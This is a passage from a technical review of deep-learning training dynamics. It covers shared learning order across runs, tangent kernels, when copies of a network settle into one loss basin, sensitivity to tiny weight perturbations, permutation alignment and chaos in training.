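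Ordinary convolutional networks follow this pattern in part. Throughout training, Hacohen and Weinshall tested 100 of them on images reduced to their strongest principal components. Accuracy peaked after a few epochs and then fell when the images kept only one or ten components, but it kept rising when they kept 100 or 1,000. This suggests that the networks relied on the strongest components early and on others later. The order in which nonlinear networks learned individual images also correlated at 0.85 with the order in linear networks.

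Hacohen and Weinshall then removed the supposed cause by whitening the images, which gives every direction equal strength. In linear networks, the shared order largely disappeared. In VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, the correlation between groups of runs fell by about half for the fastest-learned fifth of CIFAR-10 images, but mostly remained across all images. The strength of directions in the raw pixels therefore explains much of the early learning order in deep networks, but less of the later order.

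### What the fixed kernel cannot explain

If two runs have the same fixed kernel, subtracting one run's equation from the other's removes the targets. The difference $d$ between their outputs on the training images then obeys

$$\frac{dd}{dt} = -K d,$$

so it can only shrink or, in a direction with a zero eigenvalue, stay the same. On unseen inputs the gap can grow, but it depends entirely on the gap at the start: two runs that begin with identical outputs everywhere stay identical. For nearly equal starting functions to move far apart, as a rule either the kernels must differ between runs or the features must change as the networks learn. The example in the table assumed different kernels, since the two runs extended the weak pattern to the same input in opposite ways. A later part of the report, on copies of a single parent network, describes measurements of how far real kernels change.

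The deep linear networks also model early agreement but not late divergence, because their runs become more alike in every direction, first in the strong ones and then in the weak ones.

When features do change, learning can still proceed in steps. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes networks that start with very small weights. Their loss stays flat for long periods and then drops sharply, and the function they compute becomes more complex at each drop. As of September 2025, mathematicians had proved this for some linear networks and for two-layer networks on particular data, but not for deeper networks throughout training.

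An order of learning that looks like a property of the data can also depend on the optimiser and the batch size. Muon is a newer optimiser that makes the different directions in a weight update roughly equal in size. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) examines simple problems in which ordinary gradient descent learns strong directions before weak ones. Muon learns them all in parallel if it uses the full dataset at every step, but with small, noisy batches it too learns the strong ones first.

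### Might the shared examples simply be easy?

A sceptic could say that runs agree early only because some images are easy, and that any competent learner would get those right first. Meding and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They trained variants of ResNet-18 on ImageNet that differed from a base network in one respect at a time, such as initial weights, data order, hardware rounding or learning rate, and they also trained a different architecture. To compare the networks' errors they used

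$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}},$$

where agreement means that two networks are both right or both wrong on an image. The value was about 0.7 whatever they changed. For two networks with 70% accuracy, that means agreement on about 87% of images, compared with 58% if their errors were independent.

Meding and colleagues next compared 11 very different models, including some that had learned without labels or from captions. On 46.0% of the validation images, at least 10 of the models were right, and on another 11.5%, at least 10 were wrong. When the researchers removed these "trivial" and "impossible" images, agreement fell sharply, in many cases nearly to chance. People shown one trivial and one impossible image picked the one that was easier for networks 81% of the time.

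The selection itself causes part of the drop in agreement. With only two models, removing every image that both got right or both got wrong would leave no agreement, whatever the models had learned. With 11 models, the selection still lowers agreement, but by less. The comparison also used networks that had finished training, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement in the first epochs comes from easy images.

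Other controls show that how easily networks learn an image depends on more than the image itself. When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels of the mammal photographs, networks could still memorise them all, but different runs did so in different orders. Runs also had no shared order on small striped patches in 12 overlapping classes, or on points from two overlapping Gaussian distributions. Yet networks can agree without natural images. Meding and colleagues generated 100 classes of pure noise that differed only in noise strength, which made some classes much easier to tell apart than others, and networks again made similar errors.

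In *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021) found on four datasets that the order in which networks come to agree on images follows basic image statistics and seems not to depend on architecture, training settings or labels. The apparent independence from labels is hard to reconcile with the shuffled-label result. Image statistics may set the order only when the labels are related to those statistics in some regular way.

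Hacohen and colleagues also compared neural networks with AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, each trained to focus on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. On CIFAR-10, the order in which AdaBoost learned examples had a correlation of only 0.35 with the order for neural networks. When it used features from a pre-trained network instead of pixels, it became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05. Not every learner therefore follows the same order, though AdaBoost is an unusual comparison because it is designed to focus on hard examples.

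People resemble networks more closely in this respect. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), participants first learned a simple rule that covered most cases and only later learned its exceptions. At the final test, 22.2% of participants still relied on the rule alone if they had seen the simple cases first, compared with 56.9% if they had seen the complex cases first.

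Early agreement is therefore still a real effect, but the objection changes how to interpret it. Different runs agree largely because the data contain patterns that gradient descent learns quickly from any initial weights. Testing whether the runs share more than that would require using a separate set of networks to identify the trivial and impossible images, excluding those images, and tracking agreement on the rest from the first epoch.

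## Copies of one parent network: when the final basin is fixed

Copying a partly trained network and training the copies separately can show when the final basin becomes fixed. Comparing the outputs of separate runs shows when their functions diverge, but not when this happens. If copies made at step 100 end in different basins but copies made at step 2,000 end in the same one, the basin became fixed between those steps.

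### Splitting a run in two

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, turned this idea into a procedure that they call instability analysis:

1. Train a parent network from random initial weights to step $k$.
2. Make two copies of its weights.
3. Train each copy to the end with its own training noise, in this case its own data order and augmentation.
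4. Mix the two sets of final weights in different proportions and measure the error of each mixture.

If the copies finish with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the mixtures are the points on the straight line between them:

$$w_\alpha = \alpha w_1 + (1-\alpha)\, w_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The error barrier is the highest error $E$ on this line minus the average error of the two ends:

$$B = \max_{\alpha} E(w_\alpha) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(w_1) + E(w_2)\big).$$

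Here are some invented errors for two pairs of copies:

| Share of the first copy's weights | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Barrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies made at initialisation | 8% | 62% | 90% | 64% | 9% | 81.5 points |
| Copies made later | 8% | 8.3% | 9.2% | 8.9% | 9% | 0.7 points |

Only the second pair of networks ended in the same basin. The straight line between them has no barrier, which is called linear mode connectivity. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 evenly spaced points on each line, averaged the results over three initialisations with three data orders each, and treated any barrier under two percentage points as zero.

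### Early in training, but not at the start

When they made the copies at initialisation, only LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, passed this test. Its error rose by less than one point along the line. For every larger network, the error in the middle rose to the level of random guessing, even though the two copies had started from exactly the same weights. The same initialisation is therefore not enough to fix the basin. Copies made somewhat later did end in the same basin:

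| Network and dataset | Copies share a basin from | Share of training completed | Parent's test error at that point | Final test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |

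With batches of 128 images, the two CIFAR-10 figures correspond to about 5 and 2.5 epochs. By then the networks were much better than chance but still made about three times as many errors as they did at the end of training.

The ImageNet results depend on whether error is measured on the training or test images. On the training images, the barrier for ResNet-50 fell below two points later than epoch 18, and the barrier for Inception-v3 stayed above two points at every split the researchers tried. On CIFAR-10, training and test error led to the same conclusion. The evidence that the final basin is fixed early in training is therefore stronger for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet.

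Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could shrink the barrier by itself. To check this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after each split and trained every copy for the full number of steps. The barriers for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the barrier shrank because of the parent's state at the split rather than the shorter training time left.

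They also measured barriers between the copies during training. The barrier grew rapidly as the copies improved if they had split at initialisation, but copies that split at step 2,000 generally had no barrier at any epoch. The later-split copies were therefore in the same basin throughout training, not only at the end.

Experiments on pruned networks, in which most of the weights are set to zero, suggested a link between shared basins and generalisation. Pruned networks that kept 16.8% of the weights in ResNet-20, or 1.5% in VGG-16, matched the full network's accuracy only if they started from weights at which copies already shared a basin. But those that fell short also failed to fit all the training images, so they may have been hard to train rather than poor at generalising.

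### Far apart without a barrier

An earlier experiment with copies seems to suggest the opposite. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained a convolutional network with about 820,000 weights on MNIST for ten epochs, to a training error of about 1%. Lipton then made five copies and trained each on a different shuffle of the data. The copies ended about equally far from each other in weight space, as did networks from five separate initialisations. Lipton concluded that reshuffling the data was enough to send even partly trained networks towards different minima.

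However, the experiment measured the distance between the copies, not the error along the line between them. Distance does not determine this error. For the loss $L(a, b) = b^2$, the points $(-10, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$ are 20 apart, but the loss is zero everywhere on the line between them. For the loss $L(a) = (a^2 - 1)^2$, the points $-1$ and $1$ are 2 apart, but the loss rises to 1 halfway between them.

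The equal distances don't require separate minima either. Independent movements in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so copies that each move a distance $d$ from the parent end about $\sqrt{2}\,d \approx 1.4d$ apart, even on a flat surface. Lipton found that all the networks had reached zero training error by epoch 100 and kept moving afterwards, as one would expect in a flat region.

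Frankle and colleagues measured both the distance and the barrier between copies. Copies of ResNet-20 made at step 2,000 had no barrier between them at the end of training, even though they were more than half as far apart as a network travels during all of training. In unpruned networks, the distance between copies shrank smoothly as the split came later, with no abrupt change where the barrier disappeared. Lipton's copies may well have shared a basin too, since copies of LeNet, a different network, did so on the same dataset even when split at initialisation.

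Distance measures how far the weights moved after the split, and the barrier shows whether the copies stayed in one region of low loss or moved into separate ones.

### The tangent kernel changes quickly, then slowly

Something about the parent must change in the first few epochs so that later noise no longer sends its copies into different basins. Fort and colleagues looked for this change in their 2020 comparison of deep networks with kernel methods by tracking several properties of the same networks. They repeated the splitting experiment with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In their closer look at early training, the barrier fell to zero when they made the copies after two to three epochs.

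One of these properties was the neural tangent kernel, the table of how much learning from one image changes the output on another. They recalculated it throughout training. If $J_t(x)$ holds the rates at which the outputs for image $x$ change with each weight at time $t$, the kernel is

$$k_t(x, x') = J_t(x)\, J_t(x')^{\top}.$$

To compare the kernel tables $K_a$ and $K_b$ from two moments, they used a distance that ignores overall size:

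$$S = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_a K_b^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_a K_a^{\top})}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_b K_b^{\top})}}.$$

In an example with two images, learning from either one at first has no effect on the other, so the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Later, learning from either one affects both equally, and all four entries are one. The distance between the two tables is $1 - 2/(\sqrt{2} \times 2) \approx 0.29$.

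In real networks, the kernel changed fastest in the first few epochs. Its rate of change fell together with the error barrier, then settled at a low but steady level. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so scheduled cuts in the learning rate do not explain the slowdown.

A mathematical argument explains part of this link. If the kernel stopped changing when the copies were made, the outputs would be linear in the weights. The usual training losses are convex functions of the outputs, so the loss at any point on the straight line between two copies could not exceed the weighted average of the losses at its ends, and no loss barrier could form. A barrier therefore requires the kernel to change after the split. But change alone is not enough, since real kernels kept changing for well over a hundred epochs without producing new barriers. Slow change is apparently less likely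 to produce a barrier than fast change, but these measurements are correlations and do not establish why.

Fort and colleagues then tested how useful the kernel was at different times. They trained a network normally up to epoch $s$, froze its kernel, and continued training with the linear approximation

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x) = f_s(x) + J_s(x)\,(w - w_s).$$

This approximation can reweight the features the network has at epoch $s$, but it cannot build new ones. Freezing after three or four epochs gave less than a third of the error of freezing at initialisation, but matching a normal run of 200 epochs required freezing somewhere between epochs 30 and 90. The network was therefore still building useful features long after its basin was fixed.

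They also compared the linear approximation with ordinary training at a very low learning rate. The low-rate training did better only if the switch came in the first few epochs, while copies still ended in different basins. After that, it did no better even though it could still change the features, so the advantage of normal training over the frozen kernel depended on larger steps.

### Differences within a basin

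Fort and colleagues measured the disagreement between copies as a fraction of the amount expected from chance. Copies in the same basin still differed noticeably, though less than copies in different basins. Copies made later ended up more alike, even among those made late enough that no barrier separated them. They trained these copies at a constant learning rate until the distance between them stopped changing, so the later copies were not closer merely because they had less time to separate.

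Frankle and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of test images that two unpruned copies labelled differently stayed about the same whenever the copies split, and showed no relationship to the barrier. The correction for chance does not easily explain the conflict, since copies with similar final accuracy have similar expected disagreement. Differences in training length, learning rate or the range of split times might explain it, but neither experiment tested these. Pruned networks did behave as Fort and colleagues would predict. In pruned ResNet-20s, the number of differing labels fell from about 1,100 to about 350 of the 10,000 test images once the copies shared a basin. Higher accuracy accounts for only part of the drop, because the count also fell from 50% to 21% of the maximum possible at the copies' error rates.

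A line without a loss barrier may also be harder to travel along than the loss alone suggests. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, repeated the splitting experiment with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. The loss barriers again fell quickly as the split came later. But the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights move sideways off the line, was higher in the middle than at the ends, and this difference persisted at later splits than the loss barrier did.

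Curvature affects where the network moves even in a valley with a level floor. Noise keeps pushing the network off the floor and up a wall. If the walls get steeper further along the valley, the downhill direction from there points partly back towards the stretch with gentler walls. On average, this acts like an additional loss proportional to $T \ln g$, where $g$ is the curvature and $T$ is the strength of the noise, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size.

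Di Carlo and colleagues measured this push in a wider ResNet. They placed the network partway along a curved low-loss path between two solutions and repeatedly projected it back onto the path as it trained. It drifted back to the end of the path, faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, and in one case even though the loss there was slightly higher. The straight-line test may therefore underestimate how finely training noise divides a region of low loss. After a run's basin is fixed, which can happen by epoch 5, its position within the basin can still change.

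### Why the basin is settled while the functions still look alike

Earlier results showed that independent runs compute similar functions early in training, learning the same simple rules and getting the same images right. Yet the final basin is also fixed in the first few epochs. This raises the question of how the basins differ when the functions are so similar.

The next change in a network's outputs depends on its kernel as well as its current errors. Two networks with identical outputs have identical errors, but their kernels can differ because the kernel depends on the hidden units that produce those outputs.

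A network with one hidden unit and two inputs is enough to show this. Its output is $f(x) = v\,(u_1 x_1 + u_2 x_2)$. In the first network the hidden unit responds only to the first input, so $u = (1, 0)$, and in the second it responds only to the second input, so $u = (0, 1)$. Both start with $v = 0$, so they output zero for every input. We then train both on a single example, the input $(1, 1)$ with target 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5.

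| Step | Both networks on the training input (1, 1) | First network on the new input (1, 0) | Second network on the new input (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

The two networks compute the same function at the start and agree on the training example throughout, but they learn to rely on different features. At step 0, the kernel value for the new input and the training input is already 1 in the first network and 0 in the second. After step 2, every mixture of their weights also outputs 0.94 on the training example, so there is no barrier between them. This small example shows how networks can share a basin and still disagree on new inputs.

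Copies of one parent begin with the same weights and therefore the same kernel, but their first few batches differ, so their hidden units change slightly differently. Early on, when the kernel is changing quickly, a small difference in the hidden units can alter how the next batches change them, and the difference can grow. This difference isn't visible in the outputs at this stage because simple patterns dominate them, and many different sets of hidden units can represent the same simple rule.

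Basins may also differ partly in which hidden unit does which job, as with the two-unit network and its swapped copy. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), a study of how to align networks, gives some support to this idea. It describes cases in which reordering the hidden units of one trained network removes the barrier to another that started from a different initialisation. It also reports finding no such reordering early in training. Reordering cannot be the only difference between basins, though. Copies that differed only in the order of their hidden units would never disagree, but Fort and colleagues found that copies in different basins disagreed more than copies in the same basin.

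The puzzle also rests on comparisons between different experiments. Benjamin and colleagues saw the shared path in a small network trained on 5,000 images, while the basin measurements come from larger networks trained on ten times as many. ResNet-20 has a test error of about 25% when its basin is settled. Two networks with independent errors at that level would disagree on 43% of the test images, but the shared learning order found by Hacohen and colleagues suggests that the actual disagreement is well below that. A direct test would train several independent parents, copy each at many steps, and record both the function distance between the parents and the barrier between the copies. It would also need to measure whether the parents' kernels differ while their outputs still agree.

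### Does the same timing hold in larger models?

Di Carlo and colleagues' results support the early timing for image classifiers with up to 110 layers. The evidence for language models is less direct.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 models with the GPT-2 architecture and 124 million weights each. They used eight seeds, each of which set the initial weights and the data order, and did four runs per seed. In three of the four runs, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536, about 2% of the way through training, and changed nothing else. At the end of training, a changed run and the unchanged run from the same seed were 44% as far apart in weight space as two runs from different seeds, but the barrier between them was only 3% as high.

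The barrier was 0.148 nats between a changed run and its twin, compared with 4.93 nats between seeds. A rise of 0.148 nats means that, at the worst point on the line between the two runs, the correct next word-piece gets about 14% less probability on average. This small but nonzero barrier fits the idea that the basin was already largely settled at 2% of training. However, one altered row is a much weaker disturbance than a completely different data order, and the experiment used only one injection time, so it cannot show when the basin was settled.

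Two older experiments with language models bear on the timing only indirectly. *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training* (2023) mixed checkpoints from a single run of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, rather than copies trained on different data. The earliest checkpoints had a barrier between them, but from quite early in training, checkpoints could be mixed without one. *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) split language models from a shared parent, but trained each branch on a different kind of text. Averaging the branches' weights worked best when about 60–70% of the computation went into the parent, or about 40% at the next larger size. That is far later than 3%, but it isn't an estimate of when the basin was settled. With a fixed total budget, the best split also depended on how much specialised training each branch needed, and the branches differed in their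 data as well as their noise.

Most other experiments split the model into copies after pre-training and examine where fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a particular task, takes them. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) retrained the language model RoBERTa from scratch and fine-tuned copies from successive checkpoints. The copies became easier to join as pre-training went on, and were already well connected at an early stage. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that more shared training does not always bring copies closer together. After fine-tuning on two tasks about whether one sentence answers or implies another, the barriers were larger for copies made after 2 million pre-training steps than for those made after 20,000 or 200,000. One suggested explanation is that very long pre-training had made the model brittle.

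*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tuning can also lead copies of one pre-trained model into a small set of different basins. On several language tasks, copies joined by a barrier-free line tended to behave alike on out-of-distribution inputs. The choice of basin therefore matters more in practice here than it seems to in image classifiers with equal test accuracy, but this choice is made during fine-tuning, after pre-training.

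Research in 2026 on connecting large models has mostly started from finished ones. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still describes shared early training and the realignment of hidden units as the two usual ways to connect networks by a straight line without a barrier. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses the second, transforming the weights of independently trained models without changing their functions and then measuring the barrier between them. Success would show that two finished models can be aligned, but not when either model's basin was fixed. Finding that out would require copying a large language model at a series of steps during pre-training, training the copies on different data orders, and measuring the barriers at the end. At full scale, each step tested would need at least two more long training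 runs.

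## Changing a single weight: how sensitive the first steps are

Two copies of a network that train on different data orders receive slightly different updates at every step. They may end in different basins because training amplifies small differences, or because the differences from thousands of updates add up. Experiments in which the noise continues throughout training cannot separate these two causes.

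While the gap $\delta$ between the copies' weights is small, one training step changes it roughly as

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx A_t\,\delta_t + n_t,$$

where $A_t$ describes how the step stretches or shrinks the existing gap, and $n_t$ is the new gap that comes from using different batches. Suppose that training neither stretches nor shrinks the gap, and each step adds a push of size 0.01 in a random direction. After 10,000 steps the copies are about 1 apart, because random pushes add up in proportion to the square root of their number. After a single push they would stay 0.01 apart. If a single push grows, the training process itself must have amplified it.

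### One push, then identical training

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues trained a network to a chosen step, copied it and changed the weights of one copy once. Both copies then trained on the same images in the same order with the same augmentation, on hardware set to round every sum in the same way. Without the change, the two copies finished identical.

They expressed the size of each change as a percentage of the size of the network's initial weights. They tried two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation moves the weights along the gradient of one extra batch, as if one copy had taken an additional step, while a Gaussian perturbation moves them in a random direction.

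The main experiment trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, or about 64 epochs. At initialisation, a batch perturbation of 0.01% was enough to leave a large loss barrier between the trained copies. Kwok and colleagues then applied this small change to fewer and fewer weights. Changing one weight out of about a million still produced a barrier, even though the change was well below the noise from hardware rounding.

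The same perturbations had much less effect after 0.5% of training, which is only 125 steps, or a third of an epoch. By then the learning rate had warmed up to a quarter of its peak. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% of the initialisation scale produced any barrier.

The basin may not be settled by 0.5% of training. Frankle and colleagues found that copies of ResNet-20 ended in the same basin only if they were split after about 3% of training, but those copies trained with different noise at every step after the split. Kwok and colleagues compared the two methods and found that a single change to the weights, the size of one step's noise, produced lower barriers than continuing noise did. The single change therefore gives a lower bound on how unstable ordinary training is.

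At initialisation, batch and Gaussian perturbations both produced high barriers, so the instability came mainly from the state of the network rather than the direction of the perturbation. Later in training, the networks withstood Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations, which shows that stability to one kind of perturbation at that stage need not imply stability to another.

Two other experiments found a similar sensitivity by comparing predictions instead of barriers. Summers and Dinneen changed one initial weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ in one example. In one pair of networks, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Across 100 fully trained networks with one-bit changes, pairs disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, almost the same as when every source of randomness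 varied. The effect was weaker on MNIST, where pairs disagreed on 0.30% of the images with one-bit changes, compared with 0.56% when every source varied.

Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with entirely different seeds. In short training runs, disagreement was 7.0–7.5% for the single-weight change and about 8.5% for different seeds, so a tiny change takes time to have its full effect. Changes made earlier in training led to more disagreement.

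Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs before introducing noise, yet the accuracy of the finished networks varied nearly as much as when the noise was present from the start. This does not necessarily contradict the rapid drop in sensitivity, because the noise continued to the end of training, and they measured the spread in accuracy, which can stay wide even among networks in one basin. The first steps have a disproportionate effect on which basin a run ends in, but later noise can still change the finished function.

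### Warm-up, width and other settings

Kwok and colleagues also looked for settings that make training less sensitive. Barriers were lower when they lengthened the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training, and when they replaced ResNet-20 with a wider network of only eight layers and a similar number of weights. They suggest that training a wide network is more like training with a fixed kernel, in which no barrier can form. Combining the two changes lowered the barriers more than either did alone, but perturbing the network at initialisation still produced barriers.

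AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight using its recent gradients, made training less stable than SGD did. Kwok and colleagues write in the main text that larger batches improved stability and weight decay reduced it, but in an appendix they write the opposite about both. The batch-size comparison also changed the length of training, because networks with batches of 512 trained for 10,000 steps (102 epochs) instead of 25,000 steps (64 epochs). These experiments therefore do not establish how batch size or weight decay affects stability.

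Pre-trained networks were generally far more stable. In one test, a ResNet-50 learned CIFAR-100 and then CIFAR-10, with a perturbation near the start of the second stage. Perturbations of 0.001% and 1% left the trained copies 39.4 and 40.4 apart in weight space, respectively. Training had greatly amplified the smaller perturbation, but the copies stayed in one basin, with no measurable barrier between them in either case.

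More pre-training does not always help, as the fine-tuning results for language models in the previous section showed. Kwok and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. Later checkpoints, pre-trained on up to 3 trillion word-pieces, led to higher barriers than an early one pre-trained on 4 billion. An image model given an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as those of the same design without it.

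The most heavily pre-trained version of BERT, an older language model, reached the highest test accuracy on all five fine-tuning tasks, so any brittleness caused by long pre-training did not prevent better performance. Each result averages only two runs, which makes small differences between checkpoints uncertain.

### Did the copies only reorder their hidden units?

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) conjectured that most barriers between networks trained by SGD arise only because their hidden units are in a different order. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) formally defines two networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ as linearly connected up to permutation if some reordering $g$ of the hidden units makes the barrier between $\theta_A$ and $g\theta_B$ close to zero.

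Nobody can try all the orderings, so Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, in *Git Re-Basin*, developed a faster method called weight matching. It looks for the reordering $P$ that brings the two sets of weights closest together:

$$\|\theta_A - P\theta_B\|^2 = \|\theta_A\|^2 + \|\theta_B\|^2 - 2\,\theta_A \cdot P\theta_B.$$

Reordering the units does not change the length of $\theta_B$, so the closest match is the order with the largest dot product. For the two-unit network $(2, 1, -1, 3)$ and its swapped copy $(-1, 3, 2, 1)$, swapping the units back raises the dot product from 2 to 15 and reduces the distance from 5.1 to zero. In a deep network, the best order for one layer depends on the order in its neighbours. The method therefore goes through the layers repeatedly until no reordering of a single layer increases the dot product, and it can miss the best overall match.

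Weight matching can remove the barrier between wide networks that started from different initialisations. Kwok and colleagues applied it to their perturbed copies, which had started from the same weights, but it did not lower the barriers. They concluded that the copies had learned different functions and had not just swapped the roles of their units.

They supported this with a measure of how each network represents images internally. They gave 1,000 images to both copies and collected the outputs of the last block of layers in a table $X$, with one row per image and one column per unit. From this they calculated $K = XX^{\top}$, which records how similar each pair of images looks to the network. After centring these tables, the angle $\theta$ between them is

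$$\cos\theta = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}.$$

This distance is called Angular CKA. Reordering the units rearranges the columns of $X$ but leaves $K$ unchanged, so two copies that differ only in the order of their units have an angle of zero. The angle was larger when the perturbation was earlier or larger, and when the barrier was higher. Summers and Dinneen found that copies disagree after one-bit changes, which is simpler evidence against pure reordering, since reordered copies never disagree.

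The right reordering might still place both copies in the same basin, where they could continue to disagree, since copies with no barrier between them also had a non-zero Angular CKA. The failure of weight matching is only weak evidence against this, because the best reordering might leave a lower barrier than the one weight matching found. The copies' shared starting weights may also bias the search towards leaving each unit in place, even where units have exchanged roles. In the transformer models, weight matching found no reordering.

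Other properties of the networks can also hide a good match. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that making networks wider improves the averaged network, until it performs as well as the originals without any reordering. A barrier in a fairly narrow ResNet-20 may therefore partly reflect its width. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) describes earlier work showing that the signals inside an averaged network can become too uniform even after matching. Kwok and colleagues used layer normalisation, which rescales these signals for each image, so this problem was probably smaller in their networks.

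### Exponential growth and the question of chaos

The butterfly effect is a term from chaos theory, where it means more than sensitivity to small changes. In a chaotic system, small gaps grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the rate of that growth:

$$d(t) \approx d(0)\,e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{d(t)}{d(0)}.$$

$d(t)$ is the distance between two runs after $t$ steps. The runs separate if the Lyapunov exponent is positive and come together if it is negative. The strict definition of the exponent requires an infinitely small starting gap and infinite time, but training ends, and real gaps stop growing once the networks are about as far apart as they can get. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) therefore uses an exponent measured over a finite time.

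If both copies use the same batches, the noise term $n_t$ disappears. One step of gradient descent then multiplies a small gap by $A_t = I - \eta H_t$, where $H_t$ holds the curvatures of the loss. In a direction with curvature $h$, the factor is $1 - \eta h$. With a learning rate of 0.1 it takes these values:

| Shape of the loss in this direction | Curvature $h$ | Factor per step | Effect on the gap |
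| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gentle upward curve | 5 | 0.5 | Halves |
| Downward curve | −1 | 1.1 | Grows by 10% |
| Very steep upward curve | 25 | −1.5 | Grows by 50% and changes sign |

A gap grows if the loss curves downwards, or if it curves upwards so steeply that each step overshoots the bottom. If the gap grows by 10% per step, the exponential growth rate $\lambda$ is about 0.095, and a gap of $10^{-8}$ reaches 1 after about 193 steps.

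This also explains why linear classifiers are stable. Their loss never curves downwards, so with a suitable learning rate a small gap cannot grow. Summers and Dinneen found that one-bit changes to linear models altered none of their final test predictions, but the runs diverged when they added a single hidden layer.

In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) directly observed small differences in initial weights growing exponentially during training. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on MNIST and compared runs whose initial weights each differed by at most $10^{-8}$. At a learning rate of 10, the distance between runs grew exponentially for about 30 epochs and then levelled off. The average exponent over 50 initialisations was about 0.68 per epoch, so the distance roughly doubled each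 epoch. The exponential growth appeared as the learning rate rose from about 1 to 10. Training was fastest at a learning rate near 7.5, where almost every initialisation showed exponential growth.

Kwok and colleagues found no such growth over the course of training in ResNet-20, either in the distance between the copies or in the barrier. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Small MNIST network | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 |
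| --- | --- | --- |
| Images per step | All 60,000 | 128 |
| Learning rate | Constant at 10 | Rises to 0.1 over 500 steps, then falls |
| Size of the change | At most $10^{-8}$ per weight | From one weight by a tiny amount to 10% of the initialisation scale |
| Growth of the distance | Exponential for about 30 steps | Not exponential over 25,000 steps |

The time scale may explain much of the difference. Each epoch in the MNIST experiment was a single step, so the exponential phase lasted only about 30 steps. A phase of that length would take up 0.12% of the ResNet-20 run and be easy to miss in a plot of the whole run.

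The distance curves for ResNet-20 were nearly the same for perturbations of very different sizes. If all the distances had kept growing at the same exponential rate, one that started a thousand times larger would have stayed a thousand times larger. The smaller distances must have caught up, which would happen if all of them grew quickly at first and then reached a common limit. Summers and Dinneen saw a ten-point accuracy difference after three epochs from a change of about $5 \times 10^{-10}$, which also suggests very fast early growth.

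Warm-up would make this growth harder to recognise. Along a direction where the loss curves downwards, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the learning rate. If the learning rate rises linearly from zero, the logarithm of the gap grows with $t^2$, not along the straight line that a constant growth rate would give. Growth slows again as the learning rate declines.

The curvature also changes as the weights move. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) finds that an approximation with fixed curvature usually diverges quickly, while the real network keeps training stably. Exponential growth can therefore begin and then stop when the network reaches a region with different curvature.

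These explanations are inferences from the two designs. Jiménez-González and colleagues list small batches and changing learning rates as open questions. A follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), reduced the network's state at each step to a single number. Runs of the same MNIST network still separated exponentially and then levelled off after a characteristic time, but this experiment also used the full dataset at every step.

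Whether training is chaotic depends on the case. The small networks show transient chaos at high learning rates, meaning that differences between runs grow exponentially for a limited time. The term fits ordinary SGD less well, because random batches and a changing learning rate alter the update rule from step to step. The evidence for ResNet-20 shows extreme sensitivity at the start of training, but does not establish a positive exponent throughout.

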